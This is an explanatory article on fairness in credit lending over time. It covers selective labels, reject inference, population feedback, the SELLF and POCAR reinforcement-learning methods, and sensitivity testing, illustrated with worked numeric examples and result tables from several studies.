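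Sending the same number of inspectors to every site can still leave incident rates unequal. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) compares rules in a version of the environment where neglected sites can worsen at different speeds. It measures how equally each rule divides inspectors among the sites and how unequal the incident rates become. The rule that divided inspectors most equally had some of the most unequal incident rates and some of the lowest reward. In this model, an inspector lowers the rate by the same amount at every site, so equal attention can't bring unequal sites closer together. If two sites with rates of 8 and 2 each get one inspector per round, their rates will still be 6 apart when the second reaches zero.

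## Learning from loans that were never made

A bank sees repayment or default only among applicants it approved, just as an agency finds incidents only where it sends inspectors. The people the bank always refused are therefore missing from the data used to train and test its scoring model.

Applicants whom a lender rejects can be very different from its borrowers. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had approved in the ordinary way, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments. It had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of them fell that far behind.

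Ordinary loan records can't show what share of the applicants who would repay are given loans, but these figures allow a rough estimate. Monedo normally accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents those applicants, only 34% of them would have repaid, and ordinary lending reached between 36% and 72% of the ones who would have.

### Equal among borrowers, unequal among applicants

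Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups. Under its old rule, a bank approves 70 in group 1, of whom 60 repay, and 35 in group 2, of whom 30 repay. About 86% of borrowers repay in each group. The bank wants to know whether a new rule would treat the groups equally.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Old rule approves | 60 | 30 |
| New rule approves, among those 60 and 30 | 54 | 27 |
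| New rule approves, among good applicants the old rule refused | 10 of 20 | 3 of 30 |
| New rule's true positive rate among past borrowers | 90% | 90% |
| New rule's true positive rate among all applicants | 80% | 50% |

The bank can calculate only the 90% figures, so the new rule appears to treat the two groups equally. The bank doesn't know that the old rule refused 20 good applicants in group 1 and 30 in group 2, or that the new rule would again refuse most of those in group 2.

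If the bank tests its current rule on its current borrowers, the result is even less informative. Everyone in the data got a loan, so the measured true positive rate is 100% in both groups, although the rule's actual rates in this example are 75% and 50%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the gap measured this way is always zero, regardless of the true gap.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, found a similar distortion using 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Only 44.9% had led to a loan, so they fitted models to the data and simulated both the bank's decisions and the defaults. They compared the average predicted risk of applicants from disadvantaged regions with that of other applicants. For every method the researchers tried, testing on funded applicants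 alone understated the difference.

The problem is common in fairness research. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, an audit by Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues (2024) found selection bias, of which selective labels are one kind, in 85% of standard fairness data sets. Their paper, *The Fragility of Fairness*, argues that fairness should at least be measured on the people a model will be used on, instead of the people in its training data.

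### What a simulated bank knows

A real bank can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. A simulation avoids this problem because it includes a repayment probability for every applicant, even those the bank refuses.

This limits how far the 2020 lending result applies to real banks. Its equal-opportunity bank knew every applicant's repayment probability, so it could find good applicants below its threshold and lower the threshold to reach them. A bank that measured true positive rates only among its borrowers would find a rate of 100% in both groups and leave its thresholds unchanged. It would lend like the profit-maximising bank while believing that it met the equal-opportunity criterion.

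The simulation therefore shows the effects of achieving equality of opportunity, not of trying to achieve it with ordinary records. A bank with ordinary records would have to estimate whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it could err in either direction. If it underestimated repayment among refused members of group 2, it would lower their threshold too little. If it overestimated repayment, it would lend even more than the simulated bank did, and scores could fall further.

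An auditor who checks true positive rates each quarter also needs an estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. Demographic parity is easier to check because it depends only on approvals, all of which the bank can see. This practical advantage doesn't make it a better definition of fairness.

### When using a model changes the outcomes

Fairness measures can also fail when every outcome is visible. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) consider a model that predicts an outcome which the resulting decision can change. They assume that the population stays the same, including how each person would respond to getting or not getting a loan. Only the rate at which lenders approve each kind of applicant changes once they have the model.

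For applicants of a given kind, let π be the chance of approval, μ₁ the chance of the outcome with a loan, and μ₀ the chance without one. The share who experience the outcome is

(1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁

If the model leads lenders to change π, this share changes even though μ₀ and μ₁ stay fixed. The model's error rates depend on outcomes, so they change too. If they change more in one group than in the other, a model that had equal error rates in training will have unequal ones once lenders use it. The share of each group that receives a positive prediction doesn't depend on outcomes, so a model that meets demographic parity in training still meets it afterwards.

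In the simulated example, the outcome is whether an applicant buys a home. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants buy one. A loan multiplies the odds by ten, which raises these shares to 81% and 98%. The model uses only income and predicts that low-income applicants will not buy. At first, lenders approve 30% of low-income applicants in both groups. About 45% of all low-income applicants then buy a home, so the prediction is right for the other 55% in each group.

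Suppose loan officers now approve 90% of the low-income applicants in the disadvantaged group, to help people who the model predicts won't buy a home. About 76% of these applicants then buy one, so the prediction is correct for only 24% in that group but still for 55% in the other. Mishler and Dalmasso point out that such gaps can grow as the model gains influence over decisions, even though the model's purpose is to influence them.

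They recommend defining fairness by what would happen to each person under a fixed decision. The true positive rate for lending already works this way if it counts everyone who would repay if given a loan, because changing who gets loans doesn't change who belongs in that count. But the bank then needs to know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and selective labels hide those outcomes.

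The recommendation also assumes that people's responses stay fixed. Population feedback violates this assumption, because a borrower who defaults becomes less likely to repay the next loan. A bank would therefore have to keep estimating even this version of the measure.

### A method that estimates the missing outcomes

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* tests whether a bank can learn a fair rule under these conditions. Its lending environment has ten credit scores. The repayment probabilities and the starting distributions for Black and white borrowers come from data on US FICO scores. Almost half of the Black borrowers start at the two lowest scores, while the white borrowers are spread almost evenly across all ten. The bank gains 0.2 on each repayment and loses 0.8 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%.

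The proposed method, SELLF, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a decision rule by trial and error over many rounds. A second model predicts the probability that each refused applicant would have repaid. The program uses that probability to draw repayment or default at random, then calculates true positive rates from the real and drawn outcomes together.

Errors in the predictions can hide a gap. If a group's true positive rate is μ, the bank measures on average

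μ × (1 − rε/φ)

where r is the share of the group that it refuses, ε is the average prediction error among refused applicants (predicted minus actual repayment), and φ is the share of the whole group that counts as repaying once the predictions are included. In the example, the old rule refuses 65 members of group 2, of whom 30 would repay. If the model expects only 10 of them to repay, the bank counts 40 good applicants in the group instead of 60. It measures a rate of 30/40, or 75%, when the true rate is 50%. Group 1's rate is also 75%, so the gap seems to have disappeared, only because the model is too pessimistic about group 2.

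SELLF estimates this error from applicants it has approved. It gives each one a weight w, equal to how common people with those features are among the refused divided by how common they are among everyone approved so far. This is the same principle as dividing a district's finds by its chance of a patrol. If some weights are very large, the estimate depends on a few unusual borrowers, so SELLF also tries to keep the weights small. Its training combines four terms:

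- **Profit:** PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, favours decisions that earn more over time than the bank would otherwise expect. It also limits how much the rule can change in one update.
- **Measured gap:** The program subtracts β₁ × max(|Δ| − ω/2, 0) from a decision's estimated advantage. Δ is the measured gap, β₁ sets the strength of the penalty, and ω is the largest gap allowed, here 0.05. Half of ω is kept in reserve for prediction errors.
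- **Coverage:** The program subtracts β₂ times the sum, over both groups, of r/φ times the average of w². This discourages the bank from refusing kinds of applicants it has rarely approved, which gives them some chance of a loan.
- **Prediction error:** The repayment model learns from approved applicants, weighted to resemble all applicants.

The study compares SELLF with plain PPO, which optimizes only for profit, and with three methods that also account for fairness: POCAR (from Yu and colleagues), ELBERT (from Xu and colleagues) and FOCOPS, a general method for learning under constraints. These three measured fairness only among approved applicants, but another version of POCAR had access to the true gap. In a variant of SELLF, the bank always refuses anyone whose chance of approval would be below 25%.

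Each method trained for 500,000 steps and then ran for 10,000. The bank started each run with 1,000 units of money. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Method | True gap in true positive rates, percentage points | Bank's final money |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR | 37 | 1,627 |
| FOCOPS | 41 | 1,627 |
| ELBERT | 30 | 1,630 |
| POCAR with the true gap | 5 | 1,157 |
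| SELLF | 3 | 1,246 |
| SELLF with firm refusals | 5 | 1,326 |

The three fairness methods that were given data only on approved applicants mostly behaved like PPO, because the gap they were meant to reduce always appeared to be zero. ELBERT did slightly better, but its gap was still six times the limit. POCAR's two results show most clearly that the missing outcomes caused the problem, since the same method reduced the gap to five points once it was given the true gap.

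SELLF came within the limit without that information, but the bank's profit was 246, about 60% less than the 625 it made with PPO. SELLF also made more profit than the fully informed POCAR, though this is weaker evidence because each method was trained only once, and the ten runs don't show how much the result would vary if the methods were retrained.

SELLF also did not help with every measure. When the goal was to make the bank's decisions equally accurate for both groups, SELLF ended with a seven-point gap, compared with four points for PPO. When the goal was to equalise the groups' ability to repay, every method left a gap of about 42 points, even the one given the true outcomes. Better data alone can't undo the effects of population feedback or unequal starting scores.

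A real bank couldn't copy the training procedure, because it would have to practise on hundreds of thousands of applicants. The paper leaves to future work a version that learns from past records. SELLF's guarantee requires that every kind of applicant it might refuse has had some chance of approval. The variant with firm refusals breaks this condition but still did about as well as the standard version in the study's three settings (lending, bail decisions and school admission), all of which were simulated.

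### What existing records can identify

Before it pays for new data, a bank can calculate the range of results consistent with its records. In the example, the old rule refused 30 members of group 1, and anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid, so the rule's true positive rate for that group is between 67% and 100%. In group 2, where the rule refused 65, the rate is between 32% and 100%, so the bank can't tell which group the rule treats worse.

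Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out such ranges for the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Under some measures, including demographic parity, the ranges can be enough to reject a rule. If no possible set of missing outcomes would make the current rule efficient, they can construct another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

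They and Coston and colleagues need two assumptions to get a single figure. The first is that, among applicants with the same recorded features, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. This fails when a loan officer refuses someone because of a court judgment that isn't in the data. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, which fails when a bank uses a strict threshold.

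Filling in the missing outcomes costs a lender little, but it may improve a scoring model only slightly or not at all. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of using refused applicants to train a model, and only four ranked better overall than ignoring those applicants. The best reduced the share of bad loans among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%.

They had more success testing a model. They used existing scores to randomly assign likely outcomes to refused applicants, repeated this many times and averaged the results. The typical error in the estimated share of bad loans fell from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. However, they didn't test gaps between groups. If the old scores underestimate one group's repayment, the assigned outcomes will repeat that mistake.

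Banks can also buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia studied this practice in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, using a national sample of credit-bureau records. They found that ignoring refused applicants made forecasts much less accurate but hardly affected how well scores ranked people. A bank needs accurate forecasts, not just good rankings, to know how many good applicants it refused.

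Outside records have gaps too, since they don't cover people whom every lender refused. Whether someone paid a phone contract or repaid a loan on other terms may also be a poor guide to whether they would have repaid this bank's loan. The records also show how people managed without that loan, and getting it might have made their other debts harder or easier to pay.

### What it costs to find out by lending

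To see what lending to everyone would cost, suppose the example has 10,000 applicants in each group, in the same proportions. The bank gains 1 on a repayment and loses 4 on a default, so its ordinary loans earn 3,000. If it lent to everyone for one round, it would make 9,500 extra loans, of which 4,500 would default, and it would lose a net 13,000 on the extra loans. With the score changes from Liu and colleagues' experiment, +75 for a repayment and −150 for a default, the extra loans would also lower group 2's average score by 30 points.

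If the bank instead approved a random 1% of the people it would normally refuse, it would make 95 extra loans and reduce its ordinary profit by 130, or about 4%. It would estimate the 25-percentage-point gap with a standard error of about four points, which is precise enough to show that group 2 is treated worse. Detecting smaller gaps would require more loans or several rounds of data.

| Remedy | Cost to the bank | Risk to borrowers | What it can identify |
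|---|---|---|---|
| Lending to everyone at first | Very high | Many defaults at once | Repayment in the whole population at that time |
| Random approvals | Low to moderate, but continuing | Some defaults, mostly among weaker applicants | True rates in each group, within sampling error |
| Filling in outcomes | Low | No test loans, but errors can lead to bad decisions | True rates only if the assumptions hold |
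| Outside data | Price of the data | No test loans, but more use of personal records | Repayment to other lenders |

Lending to everyone for a period gives the bank the most complete data, but the data go out of date as scores change. Continuing to approve some applicants at random can track those changes. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) also proposes lending to the risky applicants whose outcomes would be most informative for the bank's model. That may improve the model faster, but these borrowers don't represent everyone the bank refused unless it selects them with known probabilities and weights the results.

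Most lenders should probably keep approving a small share of applicants at random and use predictions and outside data to make the estimates more precise. The bank should still consider who is harmed by the defaults, since 35 of the 45 expected in the 1% trial are in group 2, the group the trial is meant to help. The bank could forgive those debts or keep the defaults off people's credit records. But it shouldn't tell borrowers in advance, since people who know that a default has no consequences may repay less often than ordinary borrowers.

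## Testing whether the result survives other assumptions

In the 2020 simulation, the equal-opportunity bank widened the credit gap. The simulation assumes that a refusal does no harm and that applicants return however the bank treats them. Other researchers have changed these assumptions and found that the same constraint can close the gap, widen it or drive one group away. A lender therefore needs to check which assumptions its own results depend on.

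### If refusal harms people

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, assume that people who can't get credit fall behind. They describe each group by its average repayment probability, μ, and assume that the probabilities within a group follow a beta distribution. The average in the next round is

βpm + ν(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group that gets a loan and m is the average repayment probability of those borrowers. The factor β, just below 1, stands for the damage from defaults. Refused applicants drift towards a low level, ν.

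In their main example, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2. A loan to someone with repayment probability x contributes 0.99x to the group's next average, while a refusal contributes 0.2. Lending therefore helps the group whenever x is above about 0.2, compared with a threshold of two-thirds in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Suppose 60% of a group have an average repayment probability of 90%, another 20% average 50%, and the last 20% average 30%. The group's average is 70%. If the bank lends only to the best 60%, the group's average falls to 61%. If it also lends to the people at 50%, the average falls only to 67%.

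In the same example, the bank gains 0.25 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. If it considered only the present round, it would lend to applicants in both groups whose repayment probability is at least 0.8, and the groups would end with the same average. If it instead plans ahead with a discount factor of 0.6 and chooses each group's threshold separately, any group that starts with an average of 0.76 or more ends at 0.976, and any group that starts lower ends at 0.617. The bank will lend to a group at a loss for a while if the group's improvement will make up the loss soon enough. Otherwise it keeps the threshold high and the group stays behind.

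Williams and Kolter prove that demographic parity, equality of opportunity and a single threshold for both groups all prevent this split. Under each of these constraints, the bank cannot set a stricter threshold for the group with the lower average. In this model, a lower threshold leads to a higher long-run average, as long as the threshold stays above about 0.2. The group with the lower average therefore moves toward a higher long-run average than the other group does, until the two groups' averages meet.

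Groups can converge and still fare poorly. When Williams and Kolter ran the model on TransUnion credit scores, unconstrained lending made white borrowers much better off while black borrowers stagnated. Equality of opportunity improved both groups. Demographic parity did too, although it lowered the white group's average at first. A single threshold also made the groups converge, but it left both worse off than any other rule did.

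These results assume that the bank ranks applicants correctly. To relax this assumption, Williams and Kolter add a number α between 0 and 1 that measures how random the bank's choice of borrowers is, and replace m with (1 − α)m + αμ. If α is 0.3 in the example, the 60% who get loans repay 84% of the time instead of 90%, and the group's average falls to 58% instead of 61%.

The constraints still make the groups converge if α is the same for both. If α differs, the groups never fully converge, except in special cases such as a bank that lends to nobody. The bank makes worse choices in the group it understands less well, so that group settles at a lower level for any given threshold. This is a realistic worry, because credit scores often predict repayment less accurately for disadvantaged groups. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the remaining gap, and a small difference in α may leave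 only a small gap. Williams and Kolter also point out that in an earlier model by Mouzannar and colleagues, groups could sometimes become equal despite such unequal errors.

### If approval helps or discourages

A loan can pay for training that makes the next loan easier to repay. It can also make a borrower feel less need to keep up a good record. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) study both possibilities in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* In their model, each person is either qualified or not, and the bank sees only a score. Four probabilities describe how a group responds to the bank's decisions. Each is the chance that a person will be qualified in the next round, given whether they are qualified now and whether the bank approves them.

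Suppose a qualified person has a 90% chance of staying qualified after the decision that is better for their future, and an unqualified person has a 40% chance of becoming qualified. After the worse decision, these chances are 70% and 20%. The better decision is approval if approval helps people, and refusal if approval discourages them. The table shows the share of a group that is qualified in the long run under two thresholds.

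| Effect of approval | Strict threshold: bank approves 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people | Lower threshold: bank approves 90% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | 63% | 70% |
| Discourages | 58% | 53% |

The same change in the threshold raises the share by seven points in one row and lowers it by five in the other, so a single constraint can have opposite effects. Zhang, Tu and colleagues prove that if scores are equally informative in both groups and the groups differ only in how they respond, demographic parity and equality of opportunity never widen the gap when approval helps, and never narrow it when approval discourages.

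The results change if the groups respond alike but have different scores. Suppose unqualified members of group 2 tend to score lower than unqualified members of group 1, so fewer of them get a loan that would help them. If the bank's gain from a good loan is large enough compared with its loss on a bad one, equality of opportunity narrows the gap but leaves group 2 somewhat behind. Demographic parity may also narrow the gap, or it may overshoot and leave group 1 behind. If differences in scores and responses cancel out, the groups end up equal without any constraint, and imposing either one makes them unequal.

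In an experiment on FICO credit scores that assumed approval helps, demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equality of opportunity did. The researchers took only the starting point from the data and chose the response probabilities themselves. They warn that these probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can alter the conclusions.

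The rates may not settle. Zhang, Tu and colleagues also simulated detention decisions using data on reoffending, and the rates kept oscillating in 29% of the settings where detention made later reoffending less likely.

### If people leave

A bank's customers can go to another lender or give up on borrowing. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019) assume that people stay or leave depending on how well the system treats them. If a group has N members, a share π of them stay, and A new people arrive, the group's next size is πN + A. If π stays fixed, the size settles at A/(1 − π).

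Small differences in departure rates can therefore lead to large differences in group size. If 1,000 people join each group every round, and 5% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 leave, the groups settle at 20,000 and 10,000. A bank that minimises its total number of errors then gives group 1 twice the weight of group 2, and moves its thresholds towards those that suit group 1. If errors drive people away, the departure rates might change to 4% and 12%, and the groups would settle at 25,000 and about 8,300.

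Zhang, Khalili and colleagues prove that under these conditions, once a group's share begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking towards a lower limit. A single threshold, demographic parity and equal false positive rates don't prevent this, because none of them equalises what makes people leave. Equal error rates do prevent it, and the groups then keep the proportions in which they arrive. However, the bank may equalise error rates partly by making more errors in the group it served well, so balanced proportions don't show that people are satisfied.

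The right criterion depends on why people leave. If refusals drive them away, mistaken or not, demographic parity would keep the groups in proportion. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues propose estimating how each factor affects arrivals and departures, finding the pairs of thresholds at which both groups settle at a stable size, and choosing the pair that best preserves the proportions in which people arrive. This method requires a good model of departures, which lenders often lack.

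In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues let what applicants see happen to others affect whether they keep applying. Each simulated applicant has ten contacts, eight of them from the same group. Applicants who would have defaulted stop applying after any refusal. Those who would have repaid stop after two refusals in a row, or after one if the bank has refused their own group more often than the other among their contacts.

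The researchers compared decision rules under demographic parity, equality of opportunity, a causal constraint and no constraint. The causal constraint requires that a person's future chance of approval not depend on their group. They measured long-term unfairness by how far the two groups' outcomes diverge over time, with zero as the fairest value.

| Constraint | Applicants remaining at step 5 | Gap in remaining share, step 2 | Gap in remaining share, step 5 | Long-term unfairness, step 5 |
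|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 26.6 points | 14.0 points | 0.24 |
| Demographic parity | 18% | 9.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.61 |
| Equality of opportunity | 22% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points | 0.33 |
| Causal constraint | 24% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | 0.05 |

In the last column, a bank with no constraint looks fairer than one that follows demographic parity or equality of opportunity, partly because it lost the people it treated worst. It drove away the disadvantaged group much faster, and its measured unfairness was higher when the researchers kept everyone in the simulation. A simulation can guard against this survivorship bias by continuing to count everyone who has left.

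The causal constraint did best, but this comparison favours it because the constraint and the measure of unfairness come from the same earlier work. The experiment is a small workshop study on synthetic data with a fixed social network. Its rules for when applicants leave are harsh, since at least three-quarters had left by the fifth step under every constraint.

### When a fairer rule also costs the lender less

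On a fixed data set, making a rule fairer usually costs the lender money. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when this cost disappears after the rule has changed the population. Their lender chooses a fairness weight λ between 0 and 1, and sets the thresholds that minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on today's data. The lender applies these thresholds once, borrowers repay or default, and everyone's score changes. The lender then applies the same thresholds to the changed population. Valdrighi and colleagues call a weight dominated if some other weight does at least as well in this second round on both the lender's loss and fairness, and better on one of them.

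They define unfairness in two ways. Egalitarian unfairness is the difference between the costs that the two groups bear. Rawlsian unfairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the cost to the worse-off group. Suppose the cost is the refusal rate, and the bank refuses 20% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. Egalitarian unfairness is 30 percentage points and Rawlsian unfairness is 50%. If the bank starts refusing 40% of group 1, egalitarian unfairness drops to 10 percentage points, even though nobody in group 2 is better off. Rawlsian unfairness stays at 50%.

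**Why the lender can gain.** The bank in the earlier example breaks even at a repayment probability of 80%, because it gains 1 on a repayment and loses 4 on a default. A loan to someone at 78% loses 0.1 on average. If that person repays and their repayment probability rises to 88%, the next loan earns 0.4 on average. If they default, their score falls below the threshold, and the bank refuses them and loses nothing more. The expected gain in the second round is 78% of 0.4, or about 0.31. If the bank had refused this person at the start, it would have earned nothing in either round.

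Valdrighi and colleagues prove that under Rawlsian fairness, zero and all sufficiently small weights are dominated if lending to a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person in a state that costs the lender less than a refusal would. If refusals cost the lender nothing, this is true whenever repayment raises the borrower's score.

Egalitarian fairness requires further conditions. It can lead the bank to refuse profitable applicants in the advantaged group, so the gain in the disadvantaged group must outweigh that loss. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged group, because that would open a gap in the opposite direction.

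The comparison leaves out the first round, when the fairer rule costs the lender more. For a small change in the threshold this hardly matters, since loans just below break-even lose almost nothing. For larger changes, a lender should add up its profits from both rounds before concluding that the fairer rule earns more. The same reasoning applies to applicants just below the threshold in either group, so a bank that counted its later profits would lower both thresholds for its own benefit, even if it gave fairness no weight.

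The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants, 12% of them black, using the distribution of FICO scores and the repayment rates in each group. The lender gained 1 on a repayment and lost 5 on a default. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. The profit-maximising threshold was about 655 for black applicants and about 600 for white applicants. The table shows the results under Rawlsian fairness for different repayment rewards.

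| Score gain after repayment | Weights below this are dominated | Black applicants' threshold at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | About 550 |

The threshold for the white group did not change. The researchers rescaled both objectives, so the weights have no natural unit and the thresholds are easier to interpret.

The score gain also affects how much borrowers share in the benefit. This lender breaks even at a repayment probability of about 83%. With a gain of 150 points, a loan raises a borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above 50%, so the lender can lower its threshold a long way before the added loans reduce expected scores. With a gain of 37.5 points, the chance has to be above 80%, so the lender can lower its threshold only slightly.

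Under egalitarian fairness, the lender did best with a weight of zero. With a gain of 75 points, the threshold for white applicants rose to 700 as the weight approached 0.4. Because 88% of applicants were white, the lender lost more profit on them than it gained on black applicants.

**A lender can gain because borrowers lose.** Some lenders judge a model by its accuracy, and count refusing a good applicant as an error, like lending to someone who defaults. Suppose each error counts as 1, and an applicant has a 48% chance of repaying. If the bank refuses this person in both rounds and the score doesn't change, its expected error in the second round is 0.48. Suppose instead that the bank lends in the first round, and that a default lowers the repayment probability to 20% while a repayment leaves it at 48%. The bank will refuse the person after a default and lend again after a repayment, so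 its expected error in the second round is 0.52 × 0.2 + 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.35. The bank becomes more accurate only because a default makes the person a more obvious bad risk.

Valdrighi and colleagues found this effect in the FICO data when they let scores fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased from zero, black applicants became less creditworthy and the lender's accuracy improved. When they measured profit instead, no fairer rule improved on the profit-maximising one. The measure of unfairness can mislead in a similar way if it counts only wrongly refused applicants. If a refusal damages people's finances more than a default does, refusing more of a group's members can make the group look better treated, because fewer of them still qualify.

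These results cover a single change in the population. Valdrighi and colleagues leave longer runs to future work and say their findings don't imply that fairness is justified only when it reduces the lender's loss.

### Which disagreements data could settle

| Model | Assumed response | Constraint | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Kolter | Refused people fall behind | Demographic parity, equality of opportunity or a single threshold | Groups converge, unless the bank misjudges one more than the other |
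| Zhang, Tu and colleagues | Approval helps | Demographic parity or equality of opportunity | Gap narrows if groups differ only in their response |
| Zhang, Tu and colleagues | Approval discourages | Demographic parity or equality of opportunity | Gap widens if groups differ only in their response |
| Zhang, Khalili and colleagues | Errors drive people away | Demographic parity, equal false positive rates or a single threshold | One group's share shrinks |
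| Zhang, Khalili and colleagues | Errors drive people away | Equal error rates | Groups keep the proportions in which they arrive |
| Dankloff and colleagues | Refusals, and the sight of others' refusals, drive people away | Demographic parity or equality of opportunity | Departures become more equal, but measured unfairness exceeds that with no constraint |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Repayment raises scores; default and refusal lower them | Rawlsian | The lender can gain without harm to the worse-off group's access (one change only) |
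| Valdrighi and colleagues | Repayment raises scores; default and refusal lower them | Egalitarian | The lender gains only if profit from the disadvantaged group outweighs losses on the other (one change only) |

The 2020 simulation and Williams and Kolter reach opposite results for equality of opportunity because they assume different effects of a refusal and of a risky loan. This disagreement is mainly about facts, and a lender could learn about both effects by following refused applicants and borrowers over time. Whether approval helps or discourages people and what makes applicants leave are also factual questions. The answers may well differ between a first mortgage and an expensive short-term loan.

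Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. In Williams and Kolter's experiment, a single threshold achieves equality but does not make people better off, so whether it succeeds depends on the aim. Egalitarian and Rawlsian fairness rank some rules differently for the same population. Whether to count everyone who ever applied or only those who still apply is also a choice of measure, though here there is a strong case for counting everyone.

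Some findings seem to conflict but are compatible because they concern different outcomes. For example, demographic parity can bring two groups' repayment probabilities together while one group shrinks.

### How to run a sensitivity test

Before choosing a rule, a lender can find out which factual questions matter most, though it can't settle all of them. *FairSense* describes a procedure for this and illustrates it with a lending case.

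1. **List the settings and their possible values.** Some are choices, such as the lending rule. Others are facts about the world that the lender doesn't know, such as how far a default lowers a score. One value for each setting makes a configuration.
2. **Simulate each configuration many times.** Chance affects who applies and who repays, so one run is not enough. If n runs have average unfairness M and standard deviation s, the researchers stop once 1.96s/(M√n) is below 0.05. When runs typically vary by a tenth of their average, this takes 16 runs.
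3. **Score every run.** The main lending analysis used the largest increase in the gap in approval rates over its starting value.
4. **Estimate what drives the score.** A linear regression predicts unfairness from each setting and from each pair of settings. An analysis of variance then gives the share of the variation that each term explains. A share of 1% counts as a small effect, 6% as medium and 14% as large.

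The lending case had two rules (profit-maximising and equal-opportunity), eight values for the relative cost of a default, four for the score gain after a repayment, four for the score loss after a default and three ways of drawing score changes. The researchers ran 6,844 simulations across the resulting 768 configurations, or about nine each. The approval gap grew by 3.2 percentage points on average between the first and last steps. In around 17% of configurations, it grew by at least ten points on average.

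| Term in the regression | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Lending rule | 76.5% |
| Cost of a default | 8.7% |
| Lending rule and cost of a default together | 8.7% |
| Score loss after a default | 1.4% |
| Lending rule and score loss together | 1.4% |

The other ten terms each explained less than 1%. The approval gap grew much less under the profit-maximising bank than under the equal-opportunity bank. Under the equal-opportunity bank, the gap grew more when a default cost the lender less or lowered the borrower's score more. These two factors made almost no difference under the profit-maximising bank.

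This result does not show that profit-maximising lending is fairer, because the score measures only how much the gap grows. A bank whose gap stays at 20 points scores zero, which is better than the five scored by a bank whose gap grows from zero to five points. The profit-maximising bank may have done well partly because it was unequal from the start. A lender should repeat the analysis using the size of the final gap, and using credit scores and loans as well as approval rates.

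The percentages also depend on the ranges the researchers chose. They let a repayment add between 8 and 20 points, and might have found a larger effect with a wider range. They took the lending model from earlier studies, including the 2020 simulation, so agreement with those studies' results is weak evidence about real borrowers.

The procedure also applies to predictive policing. In the policing case in *FairSense*, the share of incidents that police discover outside predicted hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how unequally they covered the districts, and coverage became less unequal as that share rose. An agency with little time for research should therefore study what happens in the places it rarely visits before it refines its model of the hot spots.

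Trying every configuration soon becomes too slow, so the researchers also tested a covering array, a small set of configurations in which every pair of values appears together at least once. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 possible configurations, but 12 are enough to cover every pair. In the lending case, testing 33 configurations took six minutes instead of 2.3 hours and produced nearly the same ranking of the most important terms. Testing 135 configurations, which covered every combination of three values, brought the ranking even closer to the full one.

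The time saved makes it practical to vary the model's structure as well as its numbers. A lender could add settings for whether a refusal lowers a score, whether approval helps or discourages people, and whether they leave after a refusal. *FairSense* did not vary these in its lending case. Giving each setting two values would increase the number of configurations from 768 to 6,144. Judging by the models in this section, these settings could matter more than the exact size of a score change.

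The lender should also count how often one rule beats another, because a regression estimates average effects and can hide reversals. If equality of opportunity leaves a smaller gap than profit-maximising lending in 95% of plausible configurations, the choice doesn't depend much on the unknowns. If it does so in only 55%, the lender should look for the setting that reverses the ranking and measure it first.

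## Designing a rule for the long run

A sensitivity test compares rules that are already written. A designer who has a model of the loop can also use a program to search for a rule that does well over many rounds. The search can find useful rules that nobody would have proposed, but it can also find rules that succeed only because the model is wrong.

### Reinforcement learning with a fairness penalty

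The simplest way to include fairness in the search is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever groups fare unequally. Yu and colleagues object that the designer then has to choose how heavily to weigh inequality against profit, and that the program may exploit a badly chosen weight. Their method, POCAR, leaves the reward unchanged and applies the penalty to the program's estimate of how good each decision is.

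Reinforcement learning calls this estimate the advantage, written Â. It is the total reward the program expects after a decision, minus what it expects from its usual behaviour in the same situation. If a bank's future profit averages 10 when a certain kind of applicant arrives, and 12 when the bank approves that applicant, approval has an advantage of 2 and the program makes it more likely. POCAR replaces Â with

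β₀Â + β₁ min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁)

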